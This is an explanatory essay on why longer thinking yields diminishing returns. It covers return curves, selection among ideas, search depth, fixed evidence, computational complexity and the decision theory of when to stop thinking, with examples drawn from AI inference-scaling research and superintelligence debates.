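# Diminishing returns to thought: why longer reflection on a problem adds less and less

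## What does it mean to say that thinking has diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns is an idea from economics. When a producer adds more of one input and holds the others fixed, each extra unit tends to add less output than the one before. The tenth worker on a small field, for example, adds less grain to the harvest than the second did. With thinking, the input is the time or computation spent on a problem, and the output is the quality of the answer. The first hour of thought usually improves a decision a good deal, while the hundredth hardly improves it at all.

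How far this pattern extends matters most for minds that could think much longer than any person can. In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium, to dispute the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would solve the big problems of science within days of its arrival. He quoted a line from *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an essay that LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The line said that even humans could probably solve the difficulties in question "given hundreds of years to think about it". Kelly disagreed, writing that thinking alone won't cure cancer or extend life, because nobody yet has the data that a correct answer would need.

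The hundreds of years could be subjective years, which measure how much thinking a mind gets done rather than how much calendar time passes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says machine superintelligences would probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as humans. At that rate, a subjective century takes less than four days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. What such a mind would achieve in those four days depends on how much more a century of thought achieves than a year of thought.

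### One plan, four lengths of thought

Suppose a family is planning a two-week train trip with only one guidebook and one timetable, and their plan is scored out of 100 for how good the trip would be. After a minute, they have a famous city and a hotel near the station, and the plan scores 40. After a day, they have connections that work, a budget, and a museum visit on a day the museum is open, and the plan scores 85. With a year, they can compare every route in the timetable. They find a change of trains that saves forty minutes and a better order for two of the towns, which brings the score to 93, while a century of planning would bring it to 94.

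| Time spent planning | Quality of the plan | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra day | Gain per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 40 | | | |
| One day | 85 | 45 | 45 | 4.3 |
| One year | 93 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| One century | 94 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.15 |

Plotting the second column against the first gives the return curve, which shows how the quality of the answer to one problem changes with the time or computation spent thinking about it. The curve's slope is the marginal return, the gain from one more unit of thinking.

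Say the best plan that the guidebook and the timetable allow would score 95. That is the absolute ceiling, the best answer that the problem and the available information permit, however long one thinks. It sits below 100 because neither book can tell the family whether it will rain in the second week. (Forecasters have a related term, irreducible error, for the part of a prediction's error that no amount of thought can remove given the evidence.)

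But the family should stop long before 95. Trains fill up, and a plan for July is worthless in September. The value an answer loses by arriving later is the time penalty. The family could also spend its evenings on something other than the timetable, and the value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost. The value of computation is the improvement expected from one more step of thinking, minus losses such as these. The practical ceiling is the point where further thought starts to lose more than it gains. For this family, it probably comes on the first evening, at a score of about 80.

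### Four claims under one name

The claim that thinking has diminishing returns may mean any of four things, which have very different consequences for a mind with a century to think.

In the mildest sense, diminishing returns means that the quality of the result rises less than linearly with thinking time, so twice the time gives less than twice the gain. Long thought can still bring enormous benefits. If quality grew with the square root of time, each additional year would add less than the one before, but a century of thought would still produce ten times the quality of a single year.

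Logarithmic returns diminish much faster, because each doubling of effort adds only the same amount of quality. Going from a day to a year takes about eight and a half doublings, and going from a year to a century takes between six and seven. The extra 99 years would add somewhat less quality than the extra 364 days did, and matching the gain from those 99 years would take ten thousand years in total.

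Logarithmic returns are easy to mistake for steady progress on a chart. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes this point about the graphs OpenAI used to introduce its reasoning model o1. The graphs show the score rising in a straight line with test-time compute, which is the computation an AI model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. But each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation instead of adding to it, so equal gains in score require exponentially increasing amounts of computation.

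Whether quality has a ceiling is a separate question from whether returns diminish. A logarithm has diminishing returns, yet it grows without limit. If the family's plan had kept improving at the first day's rate of 4.3 points per doubling, it would have scored about 121 after a year and 150 after a century, on a scale where the best possible plan gets 95. Any quality with a maximum must therefore stop growing logarithmically at some point. Forethought's essay describes this for test scores. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, they run roughly straight between about 20% and 80%, and they bend into an S-curve once the chart is wide enough to show the ends. A ceiling also doesn't imply that progress slows on the way to it. A good solver may fill in a crossword at an even pace until the grid is complete.

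A flattening curve is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token budget caps how many a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that an apparent plateau can come from a tight budget, a timeout or a limit on the number of turns. When they raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, scores on several hard tests kept climbing well past the point where evaluators normally stop.

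Finally, returns may turn negative, so that more thought makes the answer worse. Reasoning past the point where the answer was best is overthinking, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer reasoning hurt AI models' performance. Saying that more thought makes the answer worse is a stronger claim than saying that it isn't worth the effort. The family, for example, passes its practical ceiling on the first evening, while the plan is still improving.

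Further thinking can leave people with a worse answer if they can't tell which of their answers is better. For example, a family may still have the plan it made on Tuesday but choose a worse one made on Friday, thinking it an improvement. People who could always tell would avoid negative returns by going back to the old answer whenever the new one was worse. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this argument when it assumes that performance never falls as training computation grows, since a developer can always discard a worse model and keep its predecessor.

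### What a return curve holds fixed

A return curve describes one thinker working on one problem with one body of information. A lot of disagreement about diminishing returns arises because people change one of these without saying so.

Thinking can have steeply diminishing returns on every single problem and still have steady returns across a large stock of problems. A doctor who would gain nothing from a second hour on one patient's diagnosis can spend that hour on the next patient, and over a career the number of good diagnoses may rise in nearly a straight line. The stock can also run out, at least for a given thinker. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples that can reach only up to a certain height. The robot does well until the low branches are bare, and after that more hours add nothing,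 though a taller picker would still find plenty of fruit.

Better thinking is different from longer thinking. Forethought's essay compares the two to giving an employee more years of training and giving the same employee more time for each task. Their effects can sometimes be measured separately. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared an Anthropic model trained to reason step by step with the older model he assumed it was built from. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, with 6 points coming from reasoning better at the same length and 28 from reasoning at up to 30 times the length. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the split was more even, at 9 points and 15. The two aren't fully independent, because the model had to learn to use the extra length. Better training can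 improve results at a given length and also extend the length over which more thinking helps.

A mind that is merely faster gets only longer serial thinking, a single line of thought in which each step builds on the last. Parallel thinking is many separate attempts made at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because in the hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. A hundred people who think for a year put in as many hours as one person who thinks for a century, but they can't follow a chain of reasoning that has a century's worth of dependent steps.

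For current AI models, one long attempt is less clearly the better use of computation. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), eight quick attempts came within 0.2 points of one long reasoned attempt on one programming test, using less than half the time and energy. On another test, the reasoned attempt was faster and 1.3 points more accurate. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that separate attempts tend to beat successive ones, mostly because a model given its earlier solutions copies their pattern and explores less.

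The family could also get new information. If they rang the hotel, they could learn in three minutes that the pool is closed all summer, which rereading the guidebook would never have told them. New information raises the limit on how good their decision can be, while thought only brings them closer to that limit. In these terms, Kelly's objection is that for much of science the limit stays low until somebody runs the experiment.

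*Think Twice* (2013) argues in reply to him that a given mind may need less data to reach a given conclusion than people suppose. One of its examples is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to a grid of six pixels by seven, about 168 bits, which half the people in one study identified correctly. Faces are a special case, since humans are unusually good at recognizing them and the participants had seen Napoleon's before. But the example makes it harder to be confident about where an absolute ceiling lies. When further thought stops helping one thinker, that thinker may have exhausted the data, or a different thinker might still learn more from it.

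### Diminishing on which scale?

Whether returns diminish can depend on how quality is measured. Suppose a system carries out tasks made up of many steps. Some thinking about its design raises its success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and the same amount of further thinking raises it to 99.9%. The success rate rises by 9 percentage points the first time and 0.9 the second, but the error rate falls tenfold both times.

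Another way to measure returns is by the length of task that the system can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this length by assuming that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for the length gives *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). For even odds of success, *s* is 0.5.

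| Success rate per step | Gain in percentage points | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 100 | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 10 | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 | about 693 |

The same two improvements, for the same effort each, therefore show sharply diminishing returns in percentage points, constant returns in factors of ten, and increasing returns in task length. The formula overstates how well real systems do on long tasks, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic that makes the scales disagree. When Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum over many turns without reasoning first, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier ones were in view.

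The right scale depends on what someone wants the answer for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI coding tools. One checks the code every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Her measure stops at 100%, so she gradually stops noticing improvements. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the tool can finish with tolerable errors, and he keeps noticing improvements. Similarly, chess engines have had almost no room for years to improve their win rate against humans, since any cheap phone can defeat a world champion, but their strength relative to one another can keep rising.

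Anyone who wants to let AI systems act unsupervised where mistakes could do serious harm is in the second engineer's position. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* puts the required reliability for such uses between 99.9% and 99.999%. That range spans less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the failure rate at the bottom is a hundred times the rate at the top.

Changing the scale can't turn a worse answer into a better one, so negative returns stay negative on any sensible measure. But whether returns count as less than linear, or as logarithmic, can change with the scale, and so can the practical ceiling. To find that ceiling, a thinker has to compare the gain from another hour with what they give up for it, measured in the same unit. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty that a hotel is decent isn't worth a family's weekend, but the same gain of 0.9 percentage points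 could be worth years to the people who write a passenger jet's control software.

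## Why does each further hour of thought tend to add less?

The family's scores are fictional, but several simple models of thinking produce return curves of roughly that shape. The models differ in what they assume a thinker does with an extra hour and in how sharply returns diminish. In some, quality keeps rising slowly forever, while in others it soon approaches a ceiling.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

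Suppose a thinker has one idea after another and keeps the best. The quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution, the bell curve on which most values lie near the average and extreme ones are very rare. The thinker has one idea a minute and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The table shows how far above average the best idea so far will be, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. (About two-thirds of the ideas lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

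| Number of ideas, *n* | Working time | Expected best | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | under two hours | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | two days | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | a month | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | eight years | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8,300 years | 6.09 | 6.44 |

The first two days improve on the first ten minutes by 1.7 standard deviations. The next eight years add 1.6.

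No exact formula exists for the third column. The essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, computes the values for up to 200 ideas, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, go up to a billion. The fourth column is the usual approximation, which is always too high. DasGupta and colleagues advise against it unless *n* is "fantastically large", but it makes the flattening easy to see because it is the square root of a logarithm, which already grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on choosing among AI-generated answers, uses the same expression as a limit on any selection rule, since no rule can do better than picking the best answer available.

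The bell curve isn't essential. A short proof gives a logarithmic limit for any distribution with a finite moment-generating function, *M*(*t*) = E[exp(*tX*)], for some positive *t*. Here *X* is the quality of one idea and E stands for the expected value. Roughly, the condition means that very good ideas become rare at least exponentially fast. The proof takes one line:

exp(*t* · E[best]) ≤ E[exp(*t* · best)] ≤ *n* · *M*(*t*)

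The first step holds because the exponential function curves upward (this is Jensen's inequality). The second holds because exp(*t* · best) is one of *n* positive terms, one for each idea, so it can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

E[best] ≤ (ln *n* + ln *M*(*t*)) / *t*

With *t* fixed, each doubling of *n* raises this limit by the same amount. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, *M*(*t*) is exp(σ²*t*²/2), and choosing the *t* that makes the limit tightest gives σ√(2 ln *n*), the expression in the table.

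The proof assumes that all the ideas come from the same distribution, though they need not be independent. The limit may therefore not apply to a thinker who revises an idea instead of starting afresh, because a tenth draft can be better on average than a first. But if the first revision adds one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, the total again grows logarithmically, reaching about 5.2 points after 100 revisions and 9.8 after 10,000. If every revision added a full point, quality would rise in a straight line. The mathematics doesn't rule that out, so how much revision helps has to be determined case by case.

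Heavy-tailed distributions are another exception, because extreme values are common enough that *M*(*t*) is infinite for every positive *t*. Suppose the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². Returns then still diminish, but only mildly, because the expected best of *n* ideas grows with the square root of *n*. The expected best rises from about 18 after 100 ideas to 177 after 10,000.

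Many distributions lie between these extremes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a limit of order (log *n*)^(1/θ) for a broad family of them, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 ideas to 10,000 doubles log *n*, which multiplies the limit by 1.4 when θ is 2, as for the normal distribution, but by 4 when θ is ½.

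Which of these fits real ideas is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that many intellectual and career outcomes roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which arises when an outcome is the product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. The log-normal is heavy-tailed, and the expected best of *n* draws eventually outgrows every power of log *n*. But a quality with a maximum can't have a heavy tail. If ideas were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten would average 0.91 and the best of a hundred 0.99, leaving little room for improvement.

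### Knowing which idea is best

So far we have assumed that the thinker recognizes the best idea on sight. That is realistic for a problem like opening a combination lock, where the lock opens if the answer is right. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts will all fail only 0.6% of the time.

Most plans have no such test, so the thinker must rely on an estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a problem with this called the optimizer's curse. Even if estimates are right on average across all ideas, the estimate for the top-ranked idea will be too high on average, because an error in its favor probably helped it rank first. Suppose the errors also follow a bell curve and vary as much as the quality of the ideas. The best-looking of a hundred ideas will then seem to be 3.5 standard deviations above average, when it is really 1.8 above.

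In that example more ideas still help, though by less. With other kinds of error they can stop helping. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the long-run outcome for qualities that have an upper limit:

- If the errors are normal, the choice keeps improving toward the best possible.
- If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails, the gains stop at a plateau short of the best.
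- If they are heavy-tailed, the gains eventually disappear, and the chosen idea is no better on average than one picked at random.

The difference arises because an extremely high score must come from an excellent idea when large errors are almost impossible, but more likely comes from an error when large errors are fairly common. In the second case, the score is almost no guide to how good the idea is.

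Simulations support this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the true value of the chosen candidate rose steadily with normal errors as the number of candidates increased from one to 65,536. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above zero. The downturn can also come very late. Gui and colleagues found that quality fell within 512 candidates with the heaviest tails they tried. With one much milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at that point, although their theory implies an eventual fall. In real answers from AI models, they found that downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation.

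Even normal errors can make more thought harmful if bad ideas are harder to judge than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the averages decide the contest, and with many the spread does. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

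*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, this happens at about 23 candidates. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000. Past that region, extra ideas make the final choice worse even if they cost nothing, much as the family swapped Tuesday's plan for a worse one on Friday.

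### Looking further ahead

Planning often means working out what could happen next, and then what could happen after that. If there are *b* options at each step, a thinker who looks *d* steps ahead has to consider about *b*^*d* sequences, so the depth a thinker can reach grows only with the logarithm of the time available.

A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves. A program that examines a million sequences of moves a second can look four moves ahead in one second, counting each player's move separately, since 30⁴ is 810,000. Looking five moves ahead takes 24 seconds, six takes 12 minutes, and seven takes six hours.

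A program doesn't have to examine every sequence, however. Suppose it has already found a safe move and is examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that makes the second move worse than the safe one, it can drop that move without looking at the remaining replies. This method, called alpha–beta pruning, always leads to the same choice as the full search. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it always starts with the best, the number of sequences falls from *b*^*d* to about *b*^(*d*/2), so it can search twice as deep with the same effort. A program could also consider only the three most plausible moves in each position, but it might then miss the best one.

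| Time | Steps ahead, every move | Steps ahead, ideal alpha–beta pruning | Steps ahead, three moves per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| One day | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| One year | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| One century | 10 | 20 | 32 |

With ideal pruning, the program searches almost as many steps ahead in a second as the full search does in a year. But the gains from extra time shrink in much the same way in every column, and the 99 years after the first add between one and four steps.

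Inferring quality from depth requires another assumption. If every extra step improves the plan by the same amount, returns are logarithmic. If distant steps matter less than near ones, returns diminish faster. They could diminish more slowly if looking deeper revealed much larger gains, but for quality to grow in proportion to time in the full search, each extra step would have to make the plan 30 times as good.

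The arithmetic is similar for an inventor who combines known parts. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. Even if moving from pairs to triples improves the best result as much as moving from triples to sets of four, there are about 33 times as many triples to check as pairs, and about 24 times as many sets of four as triples. Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather has a related problem, because small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially.

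### Starting with the most promising approach

People rarely work through their options at random. Say a researcher has ten approaches to a problem, and each takes a month to explore. The best would yield 50 points, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, halving each time. A researcher who starts at the top has 87.5 points after three months and 99.9 after ten. Even if the list went on forever, the total would never pass 100. In general, if the first approach yields *a* and each later one yields a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, the total after *n* approaches is

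*a*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

which approaches *a*/(1 − *r*). This is worse than logarithmic returns, although over the first few doublings of effort the two may be hard to tell apart.

The model assumes that the researcher can see in advance which approaches are promising. A researcher who couldn't, and tried them in random order, would gain about 10 points a month on average from the first month to the tenth. That return curve would be a straight line, but it would reach only 30 points after three months instead of 87.5. So a curve that flattens early may just mean that the researcher chose well where to start.

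This explanation of diminishing returns partly assumes its conclusion. It starts with a few approaches that are worth far more than all the rest, so trying them from most to least promising must bring diminishing returns. Promise plausibly often varies this much, but the model doesn't explain why it should. The model also treats the list of approaches as fixed, although a good result can suggest approaches that nobody had thought of, just as a taller picker finds new fruit in Cunningham and Shetty's orchard.

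### Working from fixed evidence

A thinker with no new observations is also limited to extracting the information already in the evidence. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, establishes that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about their source.

*The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows how fast the value of further evidence falls for a decision-maker who already has a lot of it. The decision-maker must choose one of a finite number of actions without knowing which of a finite number of possibilities is true, and can first buy any number of independent observations. The paper proves that when the number of observations, *n*, is large, the shortfall from perfect information shrinks in proportion to *ρⁿ*/√*n*, where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more informative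 observations. The value of one more observation falls at the same rate.

For example, a doctor has to decide between two equally likely illnesses using a noisy blood test. Readings follow a bell curve for each illness, and the two averages are one standard deviation apart, which makes *ρ* about 0.88. With one reading, the doctor picks the wrong illness 31% of the time. The error rate falls to 16% with 4 readings, 2.3% with 16, and 0.13% with 36. Another thousand readings could lower it by at most 0.13 percentage points.

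Making observations cheaper justifies surprisingly few extra ones. Moscarini and Smith show that at low prices, the number worth buying grows only with the logarithm of the price cut. For the doctor, making the test ten times cheaper justifies fewer than 20 extra readings, and making it 10,000 times cheaper justifies roughly 70.

The result applies only once evidence is plentiful. The first few observations may be worth nothing because none of their possible outcomes would change the decision. A return curve can therefore start flat, climb, and then flatten again. When there are many possibilities, late observations help almost only to separate the two that are hardest to tell apart.

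It is less clear how much of this carries over from data to thought. The theorem requires observations that are independent of one another once the truth is given. Some thinking comes close to meeting this condition. An engineer who reruns a simulation with fresh random inputs gets an independent result each time, although the results converge on what the model implies, which may differ from what happens in the world. Rereading one blood test doesn't provide independent observations, because if somebody mislabeled the sample, every reading will be wrong for the same reason. In cases like this, the gains from more thinking should level off sooner than the gains from gathering more data, and at a lower level.

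But thought might also do better than the formula predicts. The theorem keeps *ρ* fixed, but an hour's thinking can produce a better method, which makes every later hour more informative. The very steep fall in value also depends on having a finite list of possibilities and actions. When the task is to estimate a quantity, such as next year's rainfall, the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

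The principle that thought can't create information doesn't account for limits on what a thinker can compute. The product of two very large prime numbers determines both of them, so anyone who has the product already has all the information about the primes in the theorem's sense, but someone who can't factor it still doesn't know what they are. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and by that measure computation does create information. In chess and much of mathematics, the rules or axioms settle the answer in advance, so the thinker needs more calculation rather than more evidence.

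### Problems that grow faster than the thinker

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the amount of calculation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, *N*. If a thinker can solve a problem of size 100 in a year, the size they can solve in a century depends on how the required time grows with *N*.

| Growth of required time | Size solved in a year | Size solved in a century |
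|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100 | 10,000 |
| *N*² | 100 | 1,000 |
| *N*³ | 100 | 464 |
| 2^*N* | 100 | 106 |

Many practical problems seem to belong near the bottom. The best-known is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Every known method that solves all cases exactly needs time that can grow extremely fast as cities are added.

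In early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, used diminishing returns to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent. Naam's main example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s, but chemists still can't compute exact solutions for systems of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, need time that grows with the square of the system's size.

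If designing intelligence is an *N*² problem too, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only another 19%. Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before (2, then 1.41, then 1.19), and all the later improvements multiplied together come to exactly 2, so the AI can at most double its original intelligence. Another novelist, William Hertling (2014), called Naam's posts excellent but disagreed in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to the Drake equation for alien civilizations, in which the answer depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows well.

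Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has made a similar argument about mathematics, where some problems are provably too complicated for computers to solve. Gwern quotes both men and breaks their reasoning into steps. The steps about difficulty are that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, that anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes, and that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest. Gwern thinks each of these steps is doubtful or false. Machines overtook people at chess and Go long ago, though both games are hard in the sense Myhrvold means.

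Part of the trouble with arguing from complexity results is that they usually describe the worst case, while a thinker mostly meets ordinary cases. People have found exact solutions to traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. Another notoriously hard task is satisfiability, which means setting true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. Gwern cites a planner that solved one such problem, with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, in under 15 seconds. Protein folding, which Naam also gives as an example of a hard problem, has been partly solved too. The program AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins from patterns in known ones, without simulating the physics of how they fold.

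Gwern also objects that the theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two thinkers may face the same *N*² growth while one, with better code or specialized hardware, runs a thousand times as fast. A thousandfold speed-up lets a thinker handle problems 32 times as large when the time grows as *N*², but it adds only 10 to the size when the time grows as 2^*N*. The objection is therefore strong for problems in the upper rows of the table and weak for those in the bottom row, unless some shortcut avoids the exponential growth.

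In Naam's series of shrinking improvements, every generation of AI also has the same amount of computation. Gwern points out that the same relationship could be described as each doubling of intelligence requiring more computation than the last, and an AI able to keep acquiring computers might keep doubling its intelligence. The returns would still diminish, but the total improvement needn't stop at a doubling.

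The objection that matters most in practice is probably that people seldom need the exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. For a delivery company, a route that good is as useful as a perfect one. Further thought could also add very little, since another century of it would shorten the route by at most about one part in two thousand. Naam accepts that approximations are fast but warns that they can be wrong, which would matter to an AI redesigning its own mind.

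## When should a thinker stop thinking and act?

A delivery company with a route within 0.05% of the shortest should load its vans, because more calculation would soon cost more than the fuel it saved. The general rule is to keep thinking while the next hour is likely to add more than it costs, and to stop when the marginal return has fallen to the marginal cost. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of the answer after thinking for a time *t*, and *C*(*t*) the total cost of having thought for that long. The best stopping time makes *V*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) as large as possible, and at that point the two slopes are equal:

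*V*′(*t*) = *C*′(*t*)

This is the practical ceiling in mathematical form. Hours already spent play no part in it, since the thinker can't get them back.

The equation does not always identify the best stopping point. If even the first hour of thought loses more than it gains, the best amount is none. And if the return curve has flat stretches, the slopes may be equal at several points, only one of which is the best place to stop.

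### Putting a price on thought

Classical decision theory has no rule for when to stop thinking, because it assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Its ideal agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would, to comply with the theory, have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reprints the passage.

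The same theory implies that an ideal reasoner should never turn down free information. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls this a piece of lore, sometimes known as Good's Principle, whose defenders explain every apparent exception by a hidden cost of learning and so accept only a cost as a reason to stop.

The British statistician I. J. Good was also among the first to take account of the time and effort that thinking requires. In 1952 he observed that applying the rules of rational behavior takes both, so real agents have reason to limit how much of each they use. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces how the idea developed. In 1968 Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines to examine by how much examining each one was likely to improve its move. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the problem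 of what to think about before acting.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, doubted that people could do the necessary calculations. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a simpler procedure, now called satisficing. The thinker sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he found that a player looking for a good move instead of the best one could examine fewer than 100.

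Satisficing can agree exactly with the stopping rule. Suppose offers for a house are spread evenly between $100,000 and $200,000, and waiting for each new offer costs the seller $2,000. If the best offer so far is *x*, the next one will improve on it by an average of

(200,000 − *x*)² / 200,000

dollars, counting no improvement as zero. This equals $2,000 when *x* is $180,000, so the seller should accept the first offer that reaches $180,000.

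To work that out, the seller had to know the spread of offers and the cost of waiting. Simon mainly argued that people usually lack this knowledge, so they can't calculate how persistent to be. In his model the aspiration level adjusts instead, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. An approximate level may be good enough. A seller who settled for $170,000 would be only about $1,700 worse off on average, after counting the costs of waiting.

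### Answers that lose value with time

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied the stopping rule to emergencies, where the penalty for delay can be severe. He considered an intensive-care program that must estimate the probability of a lung condition before deciding on a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise as the program computes, but the patient is struggling to breathe. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a discount factor that starts at one and falls toward zero as time passes. The product rises at first, then peaks and declines before the program has finished its analysis.

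Urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz compared a thorough method with one that improves faster at first but does less well in the long run. The thorough method was better in the original case, but the quick one became better when the patient's oxygen dropped and delay became more harmful. When a decision is even more urgent, a default rule stored in advance may be best, even though it doesn't improve with more time.

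Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, tested these ideas with a program called Protos. They measured the harm from delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. To set the figures, they asked what risk of instant, painless death a person would accept to be cured immediately instead of treated after a given delay. Rutledge answered from his experience as an emergency physician. Protos repeatedly compared the expected benefit of a little more computation with the harm from the delay, and acted when the difference reached zero.

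In one case, Protos had to recommend for or against a dangerous ventilation therapy for a patient with breathing trouble. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy, as the full analysis would have. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the case less urgent, it ran for 40 seconds. By then it had narrowed the probability of the severe condition enough to rule the therapy out, so more computation could not have changed the decision.

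In another case, the patient had either heart failure or a dangerous loss of blood volume, and the treatment for each could kill a patient who had the other. Protos computed for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. In a more urgent version, where the patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, it made the same recommendation in 30 seconds. The value of correctly treating heart failure decayed by 0.8% a second in that version, instead of 0.1%, so waiting 115 seconds would have lost about 60% of the value, compared with 21% for 30 seconds.

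Greater urgency did not always shorten Protos's computation, however. A treatment is worth giving only if the probability of the disease is high enough, and that threshold moves as delay reduces the treatment's value. Sometimes the threshold moved in step with the program's narrowing estimate of the probability, so Protos took longer to reach a decision.

### The value of one more step

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of computation more exactly. *Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) restates their definition. The value of a step is the gain the thinker can expect from taking it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computation this takes. When no available step has a positive value, the thinker should act.

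Suppose the family on its train trip can take a coach tour worth 50 points or a boat tour. The boat tour is worth 70 points if its bar is open and 20 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. The boat averages 45, so without checking they take the coach. If they check first, they get 70 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 60. Checking therefore improves the decision by 10 points, and if the effort of checking takes away 3 points, the value of computation is 7. But if the boat were worth at most 49 points even with the bar open, the value would be −3, because they would take the coach whatever they found.

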